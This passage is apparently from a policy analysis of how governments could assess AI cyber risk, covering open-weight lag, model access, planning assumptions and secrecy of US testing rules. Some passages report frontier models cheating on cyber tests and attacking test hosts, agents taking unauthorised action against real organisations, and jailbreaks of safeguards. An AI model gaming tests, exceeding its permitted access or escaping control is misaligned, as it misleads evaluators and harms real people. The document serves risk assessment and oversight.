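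Suppose, for example, that a model tries 100 long tasks, solves 40 honestly and 30 by cheating, and fails 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the tester excludes those attempts (40 of 70), and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. If the time horizon requires a success rate of 50 per cent, tasks of this length fall outside the model's horizon on the first count and within it on the other two.

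AISI found the same behaviour in its own cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI examined broke the rules, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. The automated monitor may have missed more. Some models searched for solutions online, which makes them look better at hacking than they are. Others attacked the system that hosted the test. A reviewer should not simply discard the runs with such attacks, because breaking out of a test is itself a dangerous skill. The review should give the estimate under each counting rule and report a perfect score as "at least" the length of the longest reliable task.

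### Who can use them

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. These controls can fail. AISI took six hours to develop a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its protections, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A review that counted only customers the developer had approved would miss people who got around the controls.

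A criminal with an open-weight model has no such controls to get around. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months in AISI's tests of models from most of 2025. On The Last Ones, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025, at an estimated $46 a run compared with about $85 for the closed model. GLM-5.2 stalled well before the end of the attack, so the gang in the example could not yet rely on it to take over the whole network.

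Threat intelligence adds what the security services know about hostile groups. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that MI5's director general has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. Interest is weaker evidence than a working plan. The agencies also know most about the groups they already watch, and may find no trace of a new gang that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

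A review would need to interpret the history of attacks carefully too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions the sceptics' point that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Safeguards may have worked, defences may have held, or the groups most willing to cause damage may not have learned to use the model. A government would protect the water company differently under each explanation.

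The second link changes in a loss of control because no hostile group has to be involved. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. A reviewer would have to count a developer's or tester's own agents among the possible attackers.

### What they could attack, and whether defences would hold

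To assess exposure, a reviewer needs to know which of the water company's systems an outsider can reach and which contain known weaknesses. The UK government has begun this work on its own software. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, or about 2.5 per repository. The statement did not break these down by severity or estimate how many vulnerabilities remained. The figures cover only government software, so a reviewer cannot use them to judge the exposure of a private water company whose systems nobody has checked.

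A high count of weaknesses may mean that a department's software is poor or that its search was thorough. If the review ranked departments by weaknesses found, those that searched most thoroughly would appear the least safe. Repair times are a better measure, and the review can judge them against the NCSC's current advice that organisations identify and address vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

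Even a company with few known faults may not spot an intruder. The best evidence of whether it would comes from exercises in which a friendly team attacks the live network, ideally with a frontier model, while the company's ordinary staff defend it. Such an exercise would include the human response that Zero Energy lacked. But a company cannot safely let attackers interfere with its pumps, so part of the exercise must be simulated. Staff may also be more alert if they know the exercise is coming, and results from a few well-prepared companies would not be representative of the whole sector.

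Incident reports show what happened in real conditions rather than in exercises. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* says that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Reviewers can study these cases, but they exclude attacks that nobody detected or that companies didn't disclose, and the total number of attempts is unknown. If 20 companies report break-ins, defences did badly if there were 25 attempts but very well if there were 2,000. Reports of near misses would help to establish the total, and the government is considering how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could have organisations identify and report them.

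### What the state could do in an emergency

If the gang reached the pumps, officials would have to decide quickly who could order the company to disconnect its network, who would contact the model's developer, and how to deliver drinking water in the meantime. Written plans are weak evidence that officials could do this, and the government had only begun to write its plans for autonomous AI when Narayan addressed Parliament in October 2026.

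An exercise could test those plans by putting officials, the water company and the developer through the same few days. It would expose practical failures, such as a contact list on which nobody answers at night. But the result depends heavily on the scenario. If the organisers assume that the developer can switch the model off, nobody will discover what to do about an open-weight copy on the gang's own machines. The UK's pandemic exercises also showed that the government may not fix the problems an exercise finds.

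Expert judgement has to fill the gaps, especially for events that have never happened. To be useful, it must be specific enough to check later. Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that AI agents would breach the country's cyber defences. The warning may well be right, but it has no date or minimum scale, so almost any future break-in would confirm it. A reviewer could instead ask ten specialists for the chance that an AI-assisted attack interrupts the water supply of more than 100,000 people within two years. The review should publish the spread of answers, because readers couldn't tell from an average of 16 per cent that five experts had said 2 per cent and five had said 30 per cent.

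### How the government gets access to models

AISI has no legal right to examine a model. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, often before release. Events in September 2026 showed how another government could disrupt this arrangement.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Some accounts say President Trump made the request himself. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which is more detailed, attributes it to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems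 were secure first.

The known effect was limited. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain US organisations. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said that AISI had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models after talks with the companies and the US government, and that it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list every model, so it was unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He added, in The Indian Express' *UK given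 access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

American testing is also voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five leading developers and had completed more than 40 assessments when it announced the latest agreements. The center then had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

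A law could make access compulsory, as Senator Hawley's bill would in the United States. Compulsion would help most with a developer that had something to hide, because it would have the strongest reason to refuse. Voluntary testing also has advantages, because willing engineers can explain how to get the best performance from a model, whereas a reluctant company might hand over the minimum. A government could rely on cooperation while it works and keep a legal power in reserve.

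Britain has a harder problem because most frontier developers are abroad. Earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If British law had required Anthropic to hand over such a model, the company would have had to disobey one of the two governments. Parliament could make access for reviewers a condition of selling a model in the UK, but that would give Britain little influence over a model that the developer used only in its own country. A British review would therefore need an agreement with the US government as well as a statute.

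### The ten gaps in British safeguards

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published its report on AI safety on 18 November 2026. It had heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, current representatives of four large AI companies, AISI and government officials. The committee identified ten gaps:

1. The UK has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk it will tolerate.
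2. Public bodies have no statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release are insufficient.
5. Developers do not have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.
6. Companies have no duty to report AI incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.
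8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate routes to redress, and the rules on liability are also inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Half of these gaps directly limit what a reviewer could find out. They concern model access, verification, safety evidence, incident reports and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers matter more here than in most reviews because company staff may be the only people outside management who know what an unreleased model has done. The gap in powers to halt deployment affects the fifth link, since officials who cannot suspend a dangerous service have fewer options in an emergency.

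The first gap would matter at the end of a review. If a reviewer estimated a 1 per cent yearly chance of a serious attack on the water supply, ministers would have no agreed limit against which to judge it. The committee wants ministers to set such limits, AISI to supply technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce the rules. According to SCL, the committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also asked for legislation, after finding that regulators could not test AI systems before release or block their release.

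Both reports make recommendations, and neither committee measured the national risk. A new power to inspect models would improve the evidence for the first link and part of the second, but not for the other three links.

### Internal models and open-weight models

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and outsiders usually cannot tell how capable those models are. Even a recent test can understate what a company already has, as the change in Mythos Preview's results between April and May came from a newer version of the model. This matters most for loss of control, because a model can escape from a company's own network before any customer has used it. If disclosure is not compulsory, a reviewer can ask each developer what its most capable internal model is, when it was last tested and whether there have been any incidents, and publish which companies answered.

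Anyone can test an open-weight model, but nobody can count the people who have copied it, see what they do with it, or recall the copies. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months covers only cyber skills, so a reviewer cannot use it for biology. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Developers of open models may match the recent jumps in closed models more quickly or more slowly than they matched earlier ones.

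The 4 to 7 months start when a closed model is released. If a laboratory has a capability internally for three months before release, defenders could have 7 to 10 months before an open-weight model matches it, but only if the laboratory tells the government as soon as it has the capability.

A review should therefore record separately whether assessors tested for a danger and did not find it, did not test for it, or were refused access by the developer. A summary table that marks a danger as "unconfirmed" can make these three cases look identical. Each estimate should also give the date of its evidence and the exact version of the model. An accurate entry for the water company in December 2026 might read: two models have taken over a hardened simulated network; no public test has measured them against a staffed security team; the number of criminal groups with comparable tools is unknown;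 and the government is not guaranteed to see newer models inside the laboratories.

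## How would planning assumptions about AI be written and tested?

A government must train hospital staff and repair water networks before the evidence is complete, so it has to plan on assumptions. Officials can check these assumptions later only if they write each one down with a number, a reason and a point at which they must change it.

A planning assumption is a decision to act as if something were true, for example that defenders will have four months before an open-weight model matches the best closed one. It is easy to confuse with a forecast, a scenario or a policy goal. A forecast gives a probability, such as a 60 per cent chance that the open-weight model will catch up in less than six months. The planning assumption can be more cautious than the forecast, just as a traveller may allow for heavy traffic on a road that is usually clear. A scenario describes one possible course of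 events, such as an open-weight model catching up in two months and a gang using it against a water company. A policy goal is something the government wants, such as every water company fixing serious flaws within five days.

Targets are most harmful when officials treat them as planning assumptions. If an emergency plan assumes that water companies meet the five-day target, nobody will prepare for the companies that take thirty days.

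Most plans contain hundreds of assumptions, and only a few deserve this attention. The essay *Assumption-Based Planning* explains a test from James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who consider an assumption important if its negation would significantly change the plan. Suppose a health department assumes that using a new model will cost criminals $50 per attack. If the true cost is $500, the department would still train the same staff, so the figure doesn't matter much. But if the department assumes it will have six months to train them and gets only two, it needs a different plan.

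### Six assumptions that a review of AI cannot avoid

The pace of progress affects almost everything else in a review. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a review assumes a steady trend, a single model can prove that assumption wrong. On a similar index for cyber skills, Epoch AI placed Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. A government that had planned on the trend would have had about seven months less to prepare than it expected.

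The lag before open-weight models catch up determines when people outside any developer's control get a capability. It is also part of the warning time, which runs from the first sign of a threat to the moment it can do harm:

warning time = months inside the laboratory + open-weight lag − months before the government learns of it

With invented values of 3, 4 and 2, the warning time is 5 months. The formula does not cover a developer's own agents, which could escape before any warning.

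How soon the government learns of a capability depends on developers' cooperation. Access to models is largely voluntary, and the White House's request in September 2026 showed that a company willing to share a model may not be free to do so. Reviewers should therefore state which developers they expect to report a dangerous result, and how soon.

Assumptions about safeguards have to distinguish between types of request. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open-weight model from a Chinese company refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved developing an exploit (a working method of attack) when nobody stated a malicious purpose. People who run the model on their own machines can also remove its refusals. The prudent assumption for open-weight models is that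 safeguards will not stop a competent attacker.

Foreign access matters because another country's developers may learn from American models they cannot copy directly. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of distilling Anthropic's models. The accusation is not proof, but if distillation explains part of the progress of Chinese open-weight models, better controls on customers could lengthen the lag, and the government would have to revise two assumptions together.

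### A worked example: the open-weight lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for measurement error, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

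That is a generous rule. When the researchers required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag grew to six months. A rough check also favours the longer figure. The average gap was 8 points, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

to rise that far. Epoch AI gives two further reasons why four months may be too short: open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and leading laboratories do not always release their best models.

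Most estimates of the lag in cyber skills are longer than four months. AISI's July 2026 range of four to seven months combines results from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched one released five months earlier. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier, so its lag was longer than the published range. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2's cyber skills resembled those of a model released four months earlier, but put its overall ability six months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a newer estimate in October by comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models.

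The choice of measure can change the answer even within one test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate attack, in one of ten attempts. Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. But Kimi K3 completed only 17 of the 32 steps on average, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released more than five months earlier. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any program on the target, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

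A planner who cares about the first successful attack should use the shorter lag, and one who cares about reliable attacks should use the longer one. The table shows how a reviewer might turn this evidence into a written assumption. Its confidence level and revision points are illustrative judgements.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | An open-weight model will match the cyber skills of the best closed model four months after anyone outside the developer can use the closed model |
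| Range | Three to seven months |
| Basis | Tests by AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI between January and October 2026 |
| Confidence | Moderate: about a 70 per cent chance that the average lag stays within the range until June 2027 |
| Indicator | The lag that AISI measures on private cyber tasks within two weeks of each major open-weight release |
| Revise if | One measured lag is under three months, or two in a row are over eight months |
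| Not covered | Biology, stolen models, and harm from closed models |

The planning value is near the low end of the evidence because preparing too late would usually be worse than preparing too early. For the same reason, the revision rule requires officials to act after one short lag but not after a single long one, which might only mean that a developer had postponed a release.

The lag runs from the day anyone outside the developer can use the closed model, because companies increasingly give their strongest cyber models to selected customers first. If the lag ran from general release, a model that stayed restricted for five months could have an open-weight rival before the official lag had begun.

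The confidence level is only moderate because past lags may be a poor guide to the large jumps that closed models made in April. More recent tests suggest that some open-weight models have nearly matched them. The evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model met 27 of the 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

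### How the plan changes at two, four and twelve months

Suppose a closed model becomes able to take over the controls of water pumps. Urgent repairs at the water companies take one month, a full search for weaknesses and the resulting repairs take three, and replacing old pump controllers that nobody can repair takes nine. If work starts when the closed model comes out, each weakness stays open to attackers with an open-weight model for

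months exposed = preparation time − lag

or for no time at all if the lag is longer. The durations are invented, but any government could replace them with its own.

| Lag | Finished in time | Months exposed | What the government would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Urgent repairs | Other repairs 1, old controllers 7 | Disconnect old controllers now, and pay for repair teams before the next model appears |
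| 4 months | All repairs | Old controllers 5 | Start repairs on the day of each major closed release, and isolate old controllers until new ones arrive |
| 12 months | Everything | None | Replace controllers through ordinary purchasing |

With a two-month lag, officials would have to do most of the work before anyone knew which capability was coming. They could not wait for the closed model's release to hold a tender for repair teams, because the tender alone might take two months. No published average is this short, but Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 imply a lag close to it. The company placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of software engineering. This discrepancy is a good reason for the government to rely on an indicator that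 developers don't control.

A four-month lag allows a repair campaign after each release, but the campaigns can overlap. If stronger closed models appear every two months and each campaign takes three months, the water companies will never finish one before the next begins. They would need permanent teams, much as they would with a two-month lag.

A twelve-month lag has some precedent. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a test called WeirdML. GPT-4 is a much older model and WeirdML is a single test, so this is weak support for assuming the same lag now. A year may still be a reasonable assumption for attackers who have only a home computer, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

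The table assumes that defenders make good use of the time. A social media post reproduced on Mediafax's page describes a study of 13 large American companies that received Mythos Preview in April. They disclosed about 120 per cent more software flaws when compared with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model, and about 40 per cent more when compared with large firms from other countries. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so some of the difference may reflect how good they already were at finding flaws.

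Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A four-month lag does not protect a company that leaves a public fix uninstalled for 30 days, so the plan also needs an assumption about how fast companies install fixes.

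### Planning when experts disagree

Experts can draw different conclusions from the same data. Lyptus Research measured AI models' time horizons on cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that these doubled every 9.8 months if the trend starts in 2019, and every 5.7 months if it starts in 2024. The best models had reached about three hours by early 2026. Two years later they would reach

3 × 2^(24/9.8) ≈ 16 hours, or 3 × 2^(24/5.7) ≈ 56 hours.

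The estimates also depend on how many tokens (units of text) a model is allowed to process during the test. The estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million. That increase equals about ten months of progress on the faster trend.

Forecasts of more distant events can differ by decades. Imagine that one respected group expects AI to do nearly all expert cyber work by 2029 and another does not expect it before 2050. A planner who split the difference would prepare for about 2040, a date that neither group considers likely. The planner would do better to check first that both groups mean the same thing by "nearly all expert cyber work", and then ask which decisions depend on the date. A government short of model testers should hire some this year under either forecast. But the date matters when buying a pump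 controller that will stay in service for 20 years, because under the earlier forecast the controller would face far more capable attackers for most of its life.

When a decision does depend on the answer, a government can plan for the median forecast, a reasonable worst case, or several scenarios at once. The example below assumes that the open-weight lag will be either two months or at least four. Its figures are invented, are in millions of pounds, and include both spending and damage.

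| Plan based on | Total cost if the lag is at least four months | Total cost if the lag is two months |
|---|---|---|
| Median (four months) | 100 | 1,100 |
| Worst case (two months) | 300 | 300 |
| Several scenarios | 150 | 450 |

The median plan costs little but fails badly if the lag is short. Under the worst-case plan, the government pays for full protection whether or not the country needs it. Under the plan based on several scenarios, the government spends £150 million on measures that help at any lag. If the lag is two months, it spends another £100 million in a hurry, and the country still suffers £200 million of damage.

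The plan with the lowest expected cost depends on p, the probability of a two-month lag. The several-scenario plan costs 150 + 300p on average, compared with 100 + 1,000p for the median plan and a fixed 300 for the worst-case plan. It is the cheapest when p is between about 7 and 50 per cent, so two experts who put p at 10 and 40 per cent should recommend the same plan. If one of them put p at 3 per cent instead, their disagreement would affect the decision, and the government would have a reason to pay for more research on the value of p.

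Ministers might still choose the worst-case plan if they could not tolerate a loss of £450 million. Different costs could also change the ranking, so a review should state the probabilities at which one plan overtakes another.

Planning on a single scenario also leaves a country unprepared for other kinds of danger, as the UK's influenza plans did. Using several scenarios takes more staff time, however, and a department can quietly build its budget around the one it likes best. Worst cases can also be too unlikely to plan for. If six independent assumptions each have a 10 per cent chance of taking their worst value, the chance that all six do so together is one in a million, and a plan for that combination would waste money. But assumptions about AI are often linked, since a very capable model could both shorten the warning time and defeat safeguards. Reviewers should therefore build worst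 cases from events that could plausibly happen together, instead of taking the worst figure for every assumption.

### Finding and testing weak assumptions

RAND developed a method for writing and testing planning assumptions, called assumption-based planning. The US Army sponsored the original work, which, according to RAND, grew out of about four years of research that included long-range planning for the Army's Training and Doctrine Command. *Assumption-based planning* (Dewar, 1993) presents the method as a tool for "very uncertain times". Researchers have since used it outside military planning. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* (Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues) applies it to counterterrorism, where strong emotions make strategies hard to compare.

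A later book by Dewar, *Assumption-Based Planning*, has five steps. Planners:

1. identify the assumptions in a plan;
2. pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan would fail without them, and vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them false;
3. choose signposts, which are signs that an assumption is beginning to fail;
4. take shaping actions to keep the assumption true;
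5. take hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

Identifying the assumptions is hard because the most dangerous ones are often those nobody has written down. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Narayanan and colleagues offer a practical way to find them, which is to separate a proposal into why, what, who and how, and then check whether the parts fit together. This includes checking whether the people named in the proposal can use the tools it gives them, and whether those tools would achieve its purpose.

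Narayanan and colleagues found that four of the five US proposals they studied depended on independent auditors with the capacity and access to examine AI systems, and four depended on a government with enough technical talent. Neither condition can be taken for granted. The paper cites research on auditors' lack of independence and on poorly defined audit standards, and it notes a growing shortage of scientific and technical workers in the United States. It was also unclear whether these conditions were supposed to hold already or only later. A review can avoid this ambiguity by putting a date on every assumption.

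One proposal, California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, relied on developers being able to shut a model down completely, which they can't do once attackers have their own copy. The open-weight lag also depends on whether closed models are stolen. Three of the five proposals assumed that developers could prevent leaks and theft, but if a gang stole a closed model on the day of its release, the lag would be zero.

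Narayanan and colleagues also sort assumptions into four types, which help a reviewer search a plan for gaps. The plan for the water companies contains a factual assumption (a lag of four months), a mechanism assumption (repairs keep attackers out) and a normative one (it is acceptable for small companies to wait longest). Its capacity assumption, that there are enough engineers for the repairs, is probably the weakest. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious software flaws that became public in October 2026 and cites a report that emergency cyber teams were under strain. Lambert thought this looked like the system working. A planner should still ask what would happen if two such waves came in the same month.

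The four-month lag is load-bearing because the water companies would not finish their repairs within two months. It is vulnerable because a developer could publish a much stronger open-weight model at any time. A signpost for such a release must appear early enough for the government to act. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so a government watching for the online release would have had 11 days. Eleven days is enough to warn companies and disconnect the most exposed controllers, but not to repair a network. Officials could get more notice by asking developers about models still in training, though developers abroad may not answer.

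Shaping actions to preserve the lag include better protection against theft, stricter checks on customers who might distil a model, and agreements with open-weight developers to delay the release of dangerous capabilities. A British government has little influence over a laboratory in Beijing, so it would have to rely more on hedging. For example, it could have water companies practise running their pumps by hand, which would work regardless of how the attackers had obtained their model.

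## Should the planning assumptions be published?

A government should publish most of its planning assumptions about AI, but not all the evidence behind them. Water companies and legislators need to know if the national plan assumes that an open-weight model will take four months to match the best closed one. They can use that figure without knowing which companies would miss an intruder or how an intelligence agency learned of a gang's plans. The decision is harder when the figure itself would help an attacker.

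No national review of AI has had to settle whether to publish its planning assumptions. The closest dispute is over Executive Order 14409, under which the US government tests frontier models against secret standards.

### What Executive Order 14409 keeps secret

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create two things.

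One was a classified benchmarking process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and setting the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The other was a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may wait longer for the model. The order says nothing in the framework's section authorises a compulsory licence.

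Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. A White House spokesperson defended the decision not to broadcast unclassified material, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), though OpenAI's chief executive has said his company submitted GPT-6 Astra.

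The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the group in September. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, says that officials withheld all 60 pages they had found, including the seven-page framework, partly under the exemption for classified information. If so, either officials have classified some of the framework since August or the earlier description was wrong.

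Other critics want different parts of the process made public. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups from the left and right asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that it might have good reasons to withhold some portions. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five senators asked about standards and legal powers. Consultant De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both call for published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The last column of the table gives a judgement on each request.

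| Information | Who wants it published | Would it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of capability that make a model "covered", and the standard of proof | De Mooy | Very little |
| The framework's requirements and structure | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Very little, if officials remove sensitive passages |
| Legal basis | Protect Democracy, U.S. Senate | No |
| Criteria for trusted partners | De Mooy, Federation of American Scientists | Very little |
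| Names of participants | Protect Democracy | Possibly, because trusted partners have early access to powerful models |
| Number, length and outcome of reviews | De Mooy | Very little, although a long review might hint that a model is dangerous |

The order also has supporters, including IAPS, a policy research institute, which said the order begins to build the institutions the country will need as AI improves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the classified benchmarks as a notable shift from public-facing discussion of AI safety to national security assessment. That shift may be right for the tests themselves, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know the legal basis.

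### What readers could do with published assumptions

Outsiders can find errors that officials have missed. The Federation of American Scientists objects that under the order the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The number of readers matters too. Suppose each reader has a 5 per cent chance of noticing that an assumption is wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n readers notices is

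1 − 0.95^n

which is 40 per cent for 10 officials with security clearance and over 99 per cent for 100 readers of a published report. Real readers are not independent, and many can share a blind spot, as foreign experts did when they admired Britain's pandemic plans. Outsiders also lack secret evidence and will sometimes object to a figure that is correct. But officials can ignore a bad objection at little cost, whereas an error that nobody notices stays in the plan.

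The government's treatment of Anthropic in June shows how disruptive an undisclosed judgement can be. According to the senators' letter, the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over a security concern it did not disclose. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it had to disable both models for everyone. The concern turned out to be what the senators call a "narrow jailbreak finding", and the department fully lifted the restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations. Publishing the jailbreak would have helped people copy it, but if the department had already published how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension, outsiders could have questioned that standard without seeing the method.

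Legislators need to see the assumptions to judge whether a plan fits the danger. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) pointed out that Congress might have to vote by 30 September on legal protections for GOLD EAGLE, a government programme for sharing information about software flaws. The government says the programme needs these protections, but had not published the terms on which companies take part.

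Members of Congress can read classified documents, and that may be enough for them to decide how to vote. But a member who learns from one that the plan allows four months for repairs can't ask a water engineer at home whether that is long enough. The five senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, which would meet most of the legislators' needs without full publication.

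The argument from local services is stronger because a secret briefing can't meet their needs. The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber defence tools. Hickok (2026) notes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that even many security professionals at major infrastructure companies will not know how the government measures the danger. If the government plans on four months and a water company assumes a year, the company may hire its repair team eight months too late. No agency could give security clearances to staff at every small utility, and publishing the figure two years later would be of little use to them.

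Technology firms have a similar problem. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that companies left out of the briefings could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. A month later, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their discussions. A small developer may therefore have to plan a release without knowing what its larger competitors know about the review.

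Later readers need a record of what the government believed at the time. In December 2026 the White House said that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The article gives no figures for this judgement. If criminals broke a common encryption method in 2028, the statement alone would not show whether officials had misjudged the mathematics, expected everyone to replace the method in time, or meant only that the danger was more than a few months away. A dated, written assumption would show which, even if it stayed secret for several years.

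### What disclosure could give away

The most serious objection is that published assumptions could lead attackers to weak defences. Hickok, though a critic of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which methods of attack the government can detect. The danger depends on how specific the information is. Suppose 10 of a country's 100 water companies have nobody watching their networks at night. An attacker who chooses a company at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding one of them. Publishing only the total doesn't change that chance, but publishing the names lets him pick one of them every time.

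Publishing the national total carries some risk, because a criminal who had thought every company was well defended might now attempt an attack. But it also gives legislators a reason to pay for night staff. The objection therefore still applies to names, locations and methods, but is much weaker against national totals.

Secrecy also carries a risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. If the data were stolen, attackers would know about weaknesses that most of the affected companies did not. The government should therefore tell each company about its own weaknesses, even when it tells nobody else.

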